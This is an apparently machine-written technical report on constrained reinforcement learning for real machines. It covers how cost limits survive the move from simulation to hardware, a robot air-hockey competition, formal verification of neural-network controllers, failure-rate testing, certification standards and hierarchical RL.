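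The controller wasn't trained on a CMDP, so its results are evidence about transfer and can't show that constrained RL fails. But constrained training on the same model might not have helped. Suppose the engineers had replaced the temperature penalty with a constraint that limited the average shortfall to 1.1 K, the level the rules achieved. The policy's shortfall in the simulator was 0.9 K, so it would have met the constraint. Constrained training could have let the shortfall grow to 1.1 K where that saved money, and the policy would have gone to the plant with less room for error.

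### Why a policy at its limit has no margin

Constrained training pushes a policy up to its limit whenever more cost would buy more reward. For an optimal policy and its multiplier λ, under the usual conditions,

$$\lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) = 0,$$

so either the multiplier is zero and the limit makes no difference, or the cost equals the limit exactly. In the second case, if the real machine adds any cost at all, the policy breaks its limit.

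For example, suppose a robot earns more reward the closer it drives to the edge of a danger zone, over an episode of 1,000 steps. Its distance from the edge varies from step to step in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. To spend its full allowance of 25 steps inside the zone, it should aim to stay 9.8 cm away. If a badly mounted sensor on the real robot shifts its path 5 cm towards the zone, it will spend about 169 steps inside. That is almost seven times the allowance, because the policy had left no margin for error.

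Simulator errors also tend to make a trained policy's real cost higher than its simulated cost. Training selects for high reward and acceptable simulated cost, so it favours policies whose cost the simulator underestimates. For instance, if the simulated floor has slightly too much grip, the policy will learn fast turns that only work with that much grip.

Small errors can also build up over an episode. If the simulator and the machine would move to different next states with probability at most ε at each step, the cost per step is between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting, then

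$$\big|J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_C^{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

This holds because the chance that the two have diverged by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, and after that their costs can differ by at most 1 per step. Over 1,000 steps, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the total costs can differ by up to 50, enough to raise a cost of 25 to 75. Most machines do better than this worst case because the policy can often correct errors it observes.

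An obvious remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. In the driving example, allowing for a 5 cm shift means aiming for a distance of 14.8 cm, which corresponds to a simulated cost of about 1.5, so the engineer would have to train with that limit to get a cost of 25 on the robot. The engineer couldn't choose this limit without knowing how large the shift might be. Luo and colleagues took a similar precaution at the cooling plants by adding a margin for uncertainty to every predicted reading. A reward penalty also needs a margin, because its weight reflects the simulator's errors too.

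### Training for machines that differ

*Domain randomisation*, already mentioned for walking robots, varies the simulated machine's properties during training so that one policy learns to handle many versions. *Robust* training instead prepares the policy for the worst version in a chosen set. Applied to a cost limit, the two approaches give different constraints:

$$\text{randomised:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[J_C^{\,p}(\pi)\big] \le d \qquad\qquad \text{robust:}\;\; \max_{p}\, J_C^{\,p}(\pi) \le d$$

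Here $p$ stands for one version of the machine. The randomised constraint only requires the cost to meet the limit on average over all the simulated machines. A company that installs the policy on a single plant has only one machine, and the cost may exceed the limit on that machine.

Suppose, for example, that the driving robot is trained with its path shifted 5 cm away from the danger zone, not shifted, or shifted 5 cm towards it, each with equal probability.

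| Training | Distance aimed for | Cost with no shift | Cost with a 5 cm shift towards the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, no shift | 9.8 cm | 25 | 169 |
| Average over three versions | 12.4 cm | 6 | 68 |
| Worst of three versions | 14.8 cm | 1.5 | 25 |

Randomisation helps a lot, but the unlucky robot still exceeds its limit by a wide margin. Robust training protects that robot but makes every other robot keep a greater distance than necessary. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that robust policies tend to be too conservative, and mention "soft-robust" versions as a compromise. Finding the worst machine also takes computation. Trying five values for each of ten uncertain properties would mean testing almost 10 million combinations, so practical algorithms have to sample or approximate.

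Both methods depend on what the engineer thinks to vary. If the real robot has a delay that no simulated version contained, neither constraint covers it. In *system identification*, engineers measure the real machine and adjust the simulator or the policy to match. This can shrink the set of plausible machines and so reduce the caution that robust training requires. But the Darmstadt engineers had calibrated their model with plant data, and a large gap remained.

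The 2026 method by Vignola and colleagues, a form of robust constrained RL, and the probability-limited policies of Mestres and colleagues have both run on real robots. These results show that constrained policies can still work when moved to hardware. However, they come from the methods' own developers on machines they chose, so they are poor evidence of how well the methods would work for an average user.

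### A shared test on real robots

Independent teams competing on the same hardware would provide better evidence. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that came close to this. Each team programmed an industrial robot arm to play air hockey against another arm. Teams developed their controllers in an idealised simulator, and the organisers scored them in a modified one with lost tracking, disturbances, noise and an altered robot model. The organisers let teams test in the modified version only once a day, to imitate the scarcity of real data. The best three teams then played on real arms.

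The limits were realistic. Each of the arm's seven joints had limits on position and speed, and the mallet had to stay within the table's edges and within 2 cm of a set height. The elbow and wrist had to stay clear of the table. According to *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a controller also had to send a command every 20 milliseconds, and breaking the rules brought penalty points and could lead to disqualification.

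Even so, the standard for "deployable" was lenient. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 500 penalty points over 1,000 ten-second episodes, and each episode in which the mallet went out of bounds added 3 points. A controller could therefore move the mallet out of bounds in 166 episodes, about once a minute, and still count as deployable. The organisers had mounted the mallet on a rod designed to cope with controllers that didn't fully comply.

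| Entry | Main method | Overall score | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Imitation of an optimal controller | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | PPO with safety built into the reward | 66.2 | 341 |
| RL3_polimi | A mixture of RL and automatically tuned rules | 41.0 | 920 |
| SpaceR | RL with a learned model | 34.4 | 221 |
| ATACOM baseline | The organisers' safe RL method | 27.8 | 33 |

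In the qualifying round, which took place entirely in simulation, the safe RL method had about a tenth of Air-HocKIT's penalty points and less than half its score. Liu and colleagues say that it was the only entry to combine reasonable play with few violations. They also found that controllers trained with penalties could stay within limits in familiar situations but might fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. For RL3_polimi, they attribute the problem to the automatically tuned rules, which were highly sensitive to conditions that differed from training.

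The organisers then added each difficulty separately to see which mattered most. Errors in the robot model did little harm, because a conventional controller beneath each policy corrected the arm's motion. Most teams filtered out sensor noise. Losing track of the puck and unexpected changes in its movement did the most damage, so for this task, at least, it is not enough to get the arm's masses and friction right.

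Every team performed considerably worse on the real arms than in simulation, even though the simulator was randomised and deliberately imperfect. Gathering observations, computing an action and executing it took about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps, and the policies hadn't trained with that delay. A mallet moving at 1 metre per second travels 4 cm in that time, so a policy that planned to stop 3 cm from the table's edge would hit it. The organisers had to add a separate safety layer to protect the equipment, and each controller needed manual tuning. With these changes, the controllers played complete games.

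AiRLIHockey, whose controller relied heavily on MPC, won the tournament and did best on the real arms. Liu and colleagues conclude that their modified simulator closely predicts real results. That seems fair for which team won, but not for how well the teams played, since performance fell for all of them on the real arms. The evidence is limited, with only three teams and two recorded games on hardware. It also doesn't settle how well constrained training transfers, because the ATACOM baseline never played on the real arms in the competition.

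Hardware tests on this scale are rare for practical reasons. The organisers had limited access to the robots, needed engineers to supervise them and couldn't let teams train on them. Even so, sensing was easier than it would be in most workplaces, because a motion-capture system tracked the puck. A robot that had to find the puck with an ordinary camera would face another source of error.

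## Why a trained policy is hard to verify and certify

Before a learned controller runs a machine unattended, somebody other than its developers usually has to accept that it will stay within its limits. That person might be a plant owner, an insurer or a regulator, and a good training result only partly answers their concerns. It helps to separate three questions:

- Did training meet the constraint on average? Developers can answer this by running the policy in the simulator and averaging its cost.
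- Does the finished policy meet the constraint from every state in which it is allowed to start? This takes a mathematical proof, which needs a model of the machine.
- Will the whole machine meet the constraint in service? This also depends on sensors, timing, wear and the people who work with it.

Policy B in the motor example meets an average limit but still overheats the motor on one day in 20. A policy proven never to overheat the motor in the model may still overheat the real motor if the thermometer reads five degrees low.

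*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024) describes constrained RL as one of several training methods that make policies more reliable but typically offer only empirical guarantees, with benefits that hold in expectation. The paper's experiment used PPO to train a simulated robot to reach a target past obstacles it had no map of. The robot succeeded in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%, and the collision rate never settled at zero. A tester who watched 100 runs of that policy would have a 30% chance of seeing no collisions.

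### How a proof works

Formal verification tries to cover every allowed starting state at once. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write the loop between a policy and a plant as two equations:

$$u_k = N(x_{k-1}), \qquad x_k = P(x_{k-1}, u_k)$$

The network $N$ reads the state $x$ and outputs an action $u$, and the plant model $P$ gives the next state. The policy is safe if no allowed starting state ever leads to a forbidden one. Verification tools typically check this in four steps:

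1. Take the whole set of allowed starting states, such as every water temperature from 43 to 45°F.
2. Compute bounds that contain every action the network could output for those states.
3. Pass the states and actions through the plant model to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the forbidden region. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new set, and continue to the end of the chosen time horizon.

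Each computed set contains every state the model could reach, so if none of the sets touches the forbidden region, the policy is safe over the time horizon they cover. An overlap doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, because the set may also contain states that the plant can't reach.

Those extra states come from approximations. For example, suppose a tiny network takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs the sum of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an output range of 0 to 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons can never be positive together.

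Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. On each half, one neuron is always 0, so the upper bound falls to 1. The strongest tools combine such splits with bounds that track how each neuron depends on the input. But halving the range of each of the cooling controller's 50 readings just once would create about a thousand trillion pieces.

### Where the bounds grow too loose

Feedback makes these errors compound. Suppose the state is a temperature error $x$, the plant adds the action to it, and the network has learned the action $-0.5x$, so the temperature error halves at every step. If it starts within ±1, it is within ±0.5 after one step. A tool that bounds the state and the action separately would add ±1 and ±0.5 and get ±1.5. After ten steps its bound would be about ±58, while the true temperature error would be within ±0.001.

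Good tools avoid this mistake by tracking how the action depends on the state. They still have to approximate the network's nonlinearities, and the approximation is usually worse over a larger set. Suppose that, in the same example, the approximation error adds 0.6 times the set's radius at each step. The radius then grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per step, or about 117-fold over 50 steps. If the error adds only 0.4 times the radius, the factor is 0.9 and the set shrinks. A small change in the tool's precision can therefore determine whether it finds a proof.

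Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. For a network of ReLU neurons (which replace negative numbers with zero, as in the example), deciding whether any input in one set leads to an output in another is NP-complete. Verifying even one pass through the network can therefore take impractically long in the worst case. According to *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), computing the reachable states for a single time step of the whole control loop is also intractable.

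With no time limit, the problem becomes undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether the loop will ever reach a given set of states. This holds even for a plant that returns the action as the next state, and for networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Their proof builds a network that carries out one instruction of a simple computer with two counters. Feeding the output back runs the program, so predicting whether the loop reaches the "stop" state would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible in general.

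This result is about networks in general, and a particular cooling controller may still be easy to verify. A fixed time horizon also helps, because if the plant model is simple enough, the set of states reachable in a fixed number of steps can be computed exactly, though the computation may take a very long time.

### What the tools can handle

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points to two annual competitions that track progress. VNN-COMP tests tools on networks alone, and a category of ARCH-COMP tests them on networks that control a plant. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 control tasks. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and the time horizons ran from 0.4 to 40 seconds. Five of the tasks, one of them with two different controllers, show the range of results:

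| Task | State variables | Control steps | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 50 | All four tools found a proof, in about 3 seconds or less |
| Steering past an obstacle, standard RL | 4 | 30 | Two tools found a proof, in about 2 and 7 minutes |
| Steering past an obstacle, RL trained for robustness | 4 | 30 | All four tools found a proof, in 2 to 33 seconds |
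| Holding a small drone's altitude | 12 | 50 | Two tools found a proof, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Docking a spacecraft, standard RL | 4 | 40 | No tool found a proof for the full set of starting states |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | One tool found a proof, for a reduced set of starting states |

These tasks are small compared with real operation. The cooling plant has 50 readings and 288 control steps a day, and a robot that acts 50 times a second takes 3,000 steps a minute. The sets of starting states are also small. The drone always starts perfectly level and without rotating. For the pole on a cart, the successful proof covered only 40% of the intended range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the intended starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps made this task hard, since each step can loosen the bounds further.

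The docking controller appeared stable in simulation but was still hard to verify. One tool's bounds "exploded" over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this failure to the curved shape of the spacecraft's speed limit, which rises with distance from the target. The starting set probably contributes too, because its fastest, closest corner has a speed of 0.396 metres per second and a limit of 0.403, which leaves a margin of under 2% for approximation errors. Another tool found a proof once its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

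Training a policy on sets of nearby states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. The two steering policies have the same architecture, but only the robust one was trained this way. With a tool called CORA, the proof took 412 seconds for the standard policy and about 2 seconds for the robust one. This is a promising direction for constrained RL, though the policies in this test steer a simplified robot from one small square to one goal.

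Progress on the difficult cases is slow. The 2026 competition reused the 12 tasks from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), and the returning tools proved or disproved essentially the same ones as in 2025. One tool cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The results for networks alone look far more impressive. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) had 13 tools and 30 sets. Its winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, which included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

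But most of those problems cover one pass through the network and a tiny range of inputs. One set, on indoor robot vision, gives a camera shift of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example. The problems that come closest to verifying a controller use much smaller networks. One is to certify the stability of a simulated drone with a network of 275 parameters. Another set, cersyve, uses networks of about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and controlled systems with two to six state variables.

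Cersyve avoids the repetition over time. In place of following the plant step by step, its developers train a second network to mark out a set $S$ of states, and the tools then check two properties:

$$x \in S \Rightarrow x \text{ is within its limits}, \qquad x \in S \Rightarrow P(x, N(x)) \in S$$

If both hold, a plant that starts in $S$ never leaves it and never breaks a limit, however long it runs. Industrial plants need this kind of guarantee because their operation has no final step. But the proof must cover every state in a large region at once, which helps explain why the networks are so small.

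Robot developers are meanwhile moving to much larger policies that take in camera images and spoken or written instructions. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a typical one with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest image classifier in VNN-COMP. The paper lists a gap in safety and verification among eight barriers to running such models on robots.

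### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the model of the system, and small modelling choices can reverse the result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range in time, but a fourth found that it doesn't. The results differed because the first three assumed that the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, while the fourth assumed that it acts continuously. On a real machine, where commands can arrive late, engineers would have to find out which assumption is closer to how the controller behaves.

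People are harder to model. One benchmark system advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, but pilots can respond to the same advice with different accelerations. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the verification tools proved that a pilot who always responds moderately stays clear of the other aircraft, but showed that one who always chooses the worst permitted acceleration does not.

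In the drone problem with 275 parameters, even the plant is an approximation. To make the problem easier for verification tools, the developers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them. The resulting proof does not show how well the network matches a real drone.

Verification tools also make mistakes. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid example of it. The winner did so once, another leading tool 94 times, and an early prototype with a late bug 955 times. Some disagreements come from rounding. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each calculation, so a result very close to a limit can change from one processor to another.

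These errors are tolerable in a competition, but a regulator who accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest making each tool output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The tools are at least becoming easier to write. Two researchers worked with an AI coding assistant for two months to write the runner-up, which gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

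### How much testing would be enough

Engineers can test a policy without a plant model by running the real machine and counting failures. But rare failures take a very long time to rule out this way.

Suppose each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

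If a controller completes 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 1% per trial. For a machine that runs continuously, the same reasoning shows that after $T$ hours without a failure, the failure rate is at most about $3/T$ per hour. Showing that a controller fails less than once per million hours therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 340 machine-years. A hundred machines running in parallel would need about three and a half years. If one failed during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

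A target of one failure per million hours is reasonable, because a company running 1,000 machines around the clock would still have about nine failures a year at that rate.

Published trials are much shorter than this. The learned controller at the ETA Research Factory ran for three days, so even a run without failures could only have ruled out failure rates above about one a day. The cooling trials ran the learned controller for about 45 days at each site, so a run without failures there could have ruled out rates above one every 15 days. None of these trials was meant to measure rare failures, but trials like them provide most of the hardware evidence for process plants and buildings.

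The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the policy will face in service. A cooling plant's controller takes about 105,000 control steps a year, but these are not independent trials, because conditions are much the same from one mild afternoon to the next. If a policy fails only in a heatwave and the test year has none, the test provides no evidence about that failure.

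Engineers accept a PID controller without 340 years of testing because they can analyse how it responds, and because similar controllers have run in similar plants for decades. A neural-network policy needs so much testing because its behaviour is hard to analyse, and because a good record for one trained policy is little evidence about the next.

### What retraining does to the evidence

A record of safe operation applies only to the policy that produced it. Retraining creates a new policy, which may behave almost identically in common situations but differently in rare ones. The old record mattered most for those rare situations, so engineers can't simply add the new policy's hours to the old total.

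Lademann and colleagues expect a plant's policy to need repeated retraining because equipment gradually loses efficiency, companies add components, and electricity tariffs change. Each change may require an updated simulation model, another round of training and another search for training settings. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, states that newly trained weights need validation before release.

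The cooling controller in the trials by Luo and colleagues is an extreme case because it retrained every day. If each retrained version must be assessed separately, none accumulated more than a day of evidence. For a controller that keeps learning, it seems better to treat the trials as a test of the whole procedure, including daily retraining and its safeguards. Forty-five days without a serious failure would then show that serious failures occur on at most about 6% of days, provided later days resemble those in the trial. This evidence would no longer apply if the training procedure changed.

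If a tool can find a formal proof in seconds, developers can run it on every new policy before installing it. They can also repeat simulated tests. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 100 processors can produce 3 million hours of simulated operation in 30 hours.

Those hours only bound the simulated failure rate. If the simulator doesn't model blocked valves, they will never cause a simulated failure. Simulation is more useful for concentrating tests on dangerous situations. Suppose a heatwave coincides with a broken chiller for one hour in every 10,000, and the policy fails in 1% of those hours. That adds one failure per million hours. Engineers can create this situation on demand in the simulator, and they need about 300 tests without a failure to show that the policy's failure probability there is at most 1%.

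The saving is a factor of 10,000, but only if someone has thought of the situation and knows how often it occurs. Real operating hours are still the best check on situations that nobody listed.

Companies can also run the plant with the old controller and log what the new policy would have done. This *shadow mode* is safe and exposes obviously bad decisions. But the old controller determines which states the plant visits, so shadow mode never shows where the new policy's decisions would lead.

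### What certifiers ask for

Certification means that an independent body accepts evidence that a product meets a set of requirements. In civil aviation, developers conventionally trace software to written requirements and test it against them. They cannot trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement, so regulators have had to look for other evidence.

Some of that evidence consists of properties that a tool can check. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that Collins Aerospace proposed, partly because new products that use machine learning need approval from certification authorities. Its networks estimate how much life an aircraft component has left. The tools check that small changes in sensor readings don't change the estimate too much, that the estimate moves in the right direction as a reading changes, and that it stays within an expected range. These requirements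 are sensible, but the networks don't control the aircraft, and they were trained on recorded data.

Aviation guidance has started with models trained on recorded data before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in March 2024 that covers supervised and unsupervised learning and requires the model to be frozen before approval. The paper leaves RL for later and does not cover systems that keep learning in service. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE drafted a narrower joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which initially covers only supervised models trained before approval.

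Leaving RL until later makes sense. With recorded data, an assessor can check whether the examples are accurate and cover the intended conditions. In RL, the policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so the assessor would also have to examine the simulator, the reward and how the policy explored. EASA has since been turning its guidance into rules, so the scope may change.

In factories and process plants, the usual framework is *functional safety*, which concerns equipment whose failure could hurt people. The main standard, IEC 61508, sets four levels of reliability for safety functions. For a function that operates continuously, the second-lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the target in the testing example. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR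 5469, gives guidance on using AI in and around safety functions but sets no requirements, so an RL developer cannot certify a policy against it.

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. This requirement clearly covers a controller that keeps learning while it performs a safety function. It is less clear whether it covers a policy that was trained with RL and then frozen. A learned controller that only saves energy, while a conventional system performs the safety function, appears to be exempt. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to avoid using machine learning in safety functions.

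None of these documents offers an established route for certifying an RL policy that is itself responsible for safety. A developer can still present an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. For a learned controller, the argument might combine a proof over a limited set of states, simulated tests of known hazards and a period of supervised operation. The assessor would look for gaps, such as a starting state the proof doesn't cover. The flexibility of this approach helps with new technology, but it makes the outcome of the assessment harder to predict before a company has paid for the work.

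### Whether operators accept the controller

Plant operators also have to accept the controller, and they can usually switch it off. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept even a policy that performs well if it runs the plant very differently from the familiar rules. They consider this a broader problem than explaining single actions.

The study's controller constantly switches the storage tank and leaves the second heat and power unit idle. An operator seeing this for the first time could reasonably suspect a faulty sensor or a broken unit. Operators who treat every odd pattern as a fault will keep returning to the old rules and lose any savings, but if they learn to ignore odd patterns, they may miss a real fault.

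Unfamiliar behaviour is sometimes correct. The cooling controller used a setpoint of 47°F to allow for a mismatch between two thermometers, but an operator who didn't know this would think it clearly violated the 45°F limit. A short note giving the expected reading at the master sensor would let the operator check the decision within minutes.

The EU Machinery Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour or some autonomy, where relevant, to communicate what they are about to do, and why, in a way that operators can understand. A conventional controller can meet this requirement by displaying the rule it is following, but a neural network has no such rule to display, so its developers have to build the explanation separately and then check that it matches what the policy does.

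### Whether a safeguard can carry the safety case

A strong reply to all of these difficulties is that the policy doesn't need to be certified if a simple safeguard can override it, because the safety case can then rest on the safeguard.

Testing the policy and its safeguard separately can take much less time. Suppose the policy needs the safeguard at most once in 1,000 hours, and the safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 uses. Together they fail about once in a million hours. Showing the first figure takes about 3,000 hours of operation without the safeguard acting, or four months on one machine. Showing the second takes about 3,000 successful tests in which engineers deliberately trigger the safeguard. These two steps replace 340 machine-years of testing.

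In Kim and colleagues' formal version, a program checks before the robot runs that the safety filter, called a shield, can find a permitted action for every possible observation. The check doesn't examine the neural network, so the network can be any size, and retraining it doesn't invalidate the proof. The proof does depend on a correct model of how the robot's movements affect its safety.

The multiplication is valid only if the policy and the safeguard fail independently. If both read the same thermometer, and it sticks at a normal value once in 100,000 hours while the water is warming, the policy lets the water overheat and the safeguard does nothing. This fault alone would cause ten failures per million hours, ten times the target. A separate sensor for the safeguard may therefore improve safety more than a better policy would.

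A safeguard also covers only the limit it enforces. At the ETA Research Factory, for example, the fallback controller did little to reduce the shortfall in supply temperature. The shortfall affected service rather than safety, so it could be acceptable in a safety case, though a customer might still object to it.

This reply seems right for machines with a reliable safe state, and it helps explain why companies rarely use constrained training. If the safety case rests on the safeguard, meeting a cost limit in training does not by itself count toward certification. It can still make the safeguard act less often, which reduces interruptions and wear. But a well-chosen reward penalty can do the same, and in either case the company can measure the result by counting how often the safeguard acts.

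## Why learned hierarchies are rare in working machines

A safeguard that keeps a machine within its limits can't help it finish a long job. At 50 actions a second, a robot that cleans a house for 20 minutes takes 60,000 actions. In principle, hierarchical RL suits jobs of this length, but engineers usually design at least one level of a robot's controller by hand. Training both levels is difficult, and constraints make it harder.

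### Options, managers and workers

The *options* framework, which dates from the 1990s, treats a whole skill as one long action. As Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, define it, an option consists of:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the skill may start
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the skill runs
- a termination condition, which determines when the skill ends.

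At a cooling plant, the option "run chiller 2" might start only if that chiller has been off for two hours. Its policy would adjust the water temperature every five minutes, and it would end after two hours. If an option $o$ lasts $k$ steps, its value to the high-level policy is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k},o')\Big].$$

Researchers call a policy without such levels *flat*.

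In a manager-worker scheme, the high-level policy (the manager) sets a target instead of choosing from a list of skills. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a well-known version called HIRO. Every $c$ steps, the manager outputs a goal $g$, which is a desired change in the robot's state. The worker's reward at each step is minus the distance still to go:

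$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

If the goal is 2 metres forward and the first step covers 10 centimetres, the worker's reward is −1.9 and the remaining goal is 1.9 metres. The worker therefore gets useful feedback from the start, long before the robot completes the task. The manager's reward is the task's reward, summed over the $c$ steps.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot that had to push blocks aside or use one as a bridge. Training took a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real-time operation.

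### How the manager's experience goes out of date

The two levels interfere with each other when they learn together:

1. Early in training, the manager sets a goal of 2 metres forward. The worker can barely walk, and the robot falls after 30 centimetres.
2. The algorithm stores a record that this goal, in this state, led to a fall and a low reward.
3. With practice, the worker learns to walk 2 metres reliably.
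4. The manager trains on the old record and learns to avoid a goal that would now succeed.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the manager's data mix the effects of its own choices with those of changes in the worker. Discarding old data would solve this, but the algorithm would need far more new data.

HIRO instead rewrites the goals in old records. For each record, it compares ten candidates: the original goal, the movement the robot achieved, and eight random goals near that movement. It keeps the candidate that would bring the current worker's actions closest to the recorded ones. In the example, the new goal might be about 30 centimetres forward. A simpler method, hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), always replaces the goal with the state the robot reached.

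Both corrections have known weaknesses. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) argues that HAC's substituted goals fit the past worker rather than the current one. *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (2022) argues that relabelling does too little to make the manager choose goals that suit the current worker.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) shows that the problem returns when the surroundings change by themselves. If the goal is a doorway with an automatic door, a fast worker gets there while the door is open and a slow one after it has closed, but the corrected record gives the same goal for both. To address this, the paper attaches a time to each subgoal. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) still describes outdated experience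 as the biggest challenge in reusing old data to train a hierarchy, and it uses a correction much like HIRO's.

On a real machine, the problem can continue after training, because a worn joint changes what the worker achieves with a given subgoal even if its network hasn't changed.

The simplest solution is to train the worker first, freeze it, and then train the manager. The manager learns from stable data, but somebody has to decide before the manager exists what the worker should learn.

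### Skills that collapse

Researchers want the algorithm to discover useful skills (options) by itself. Nachum and colleagues note that learning options and the high-level policy together often produces options that end after a single step, or one option that runs for the whole episode. In either case, the hierarchy behaves like a flat policy.

This collapse is unsurprising because a flat policy can in principle earn as much reward as a hierarchy, so maximizing reward does not require keeping the skills separate. Developers can add a penalty for switching between options, but they have to tune it. If the penalty is too small, the options still end at every step, and if it is too large, one option runs almost all the time.

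Another approach rewards skills for being distinguishable. If $z$ is the skill's label, the algorithm maximises the mutual information between the label and the robot's movements:

$$I(s_t,s_{t+1};z) = H(s_t,s_{t+1}) - H(s_t,s_{t+1}\mid z)$$

$H$ measures how varied the movements are. Four equally common skills that an observer could always tell apart score 2 bits, and skills that all look the same score 0. But four different ways of falling over would also score 2 bits, so this reward alone does not ensure that the skills are useful. Tang and colleagues treat the choice of skills as an open question, and note that some successful robots use skills and rewards specified by hand.

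### What a hierarchy adds besides exploration

A hierarchy's advantage comes partly from better exploration. A robot that steps left or right at random needs about 10,000 steps to get 100 steps from its starting point. If it holds each direction for ten steps, it needs about 1,000. A manager that keeps each goal for ten steps produces this sustained movement, but so does a flat learner that repeats each random action ten times. Faster learning is therefore weak evidence that the hierarchy itself is useful.

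Cipollone and colleagues give conditions under which a hierarchy can also shorten the planning problem. Moves between regions of the state space must be slow compared with single actions, and rewards must be rare. A delivery robot that earns its reward on arrival fits both conditions, but a cooling plant fits the second poorly because its reward arrives every five minutes.

Wen and colleagues found that a hierarchy learns more efficiently when many subproblems are alike. A robot that has to open 50 similar doors can learn to open one and reuse the skill. Many industrial plants offer less repetition, since each boiler or tank may have its own role.

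### Dividing a limit between subgoals

Under a constraint, a hierarchy also has to divide the allowance among its subtasks, which a flat policy doesn't. Suppose a delivery robot may spend 25 seconds close to people during a trip with five legs. The manager could allow 5 seconds per leg, but if one leg crosses a crowded lobby and needs 15 seconds, the robot has to make a long detour there while the other legs leave much of their allowance unused.

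A better manager would set a different allowance for each leg, so it would have to predict how much the worker will use on each one, and this changes as the worker learns. The worker would also have to perform well under any allowance. In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) consider existing constrained RL unable to meet either requirement. That seems slightly too pessimistic about the worker, because budgeted policies already take their allowance as an input.

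Limits on the probability of a violation are even harder to divide among subgoals. If a worker has an independent 99% chance of staying safe in each subgoal, it completes 100 of them without a violation only 37% of the time (0.99^100). For a 99% chance of completing the whole task safely, each subgoal must be safe about 99.99% of the time. Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a violation to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

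The share of tasks completed without a violation depends heavily on whether the subgoals fail independently. If one faulty sensor causes every violation in the same runs, 99% of tasks could still be free of violations, but if the violations always fall in different runs, the figure could be zero. Engineers therefore can't infer much about the safety of a long task from the safety figure for a single skill unless they know which failures the subgoals share.

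Limits that apply at every step, such as a maximum torque, are easier to handle because they don't have to be divided between the manager and the worker. The worker alone can enforce such a limit, as long as it does so for every subgoal the manager might set.

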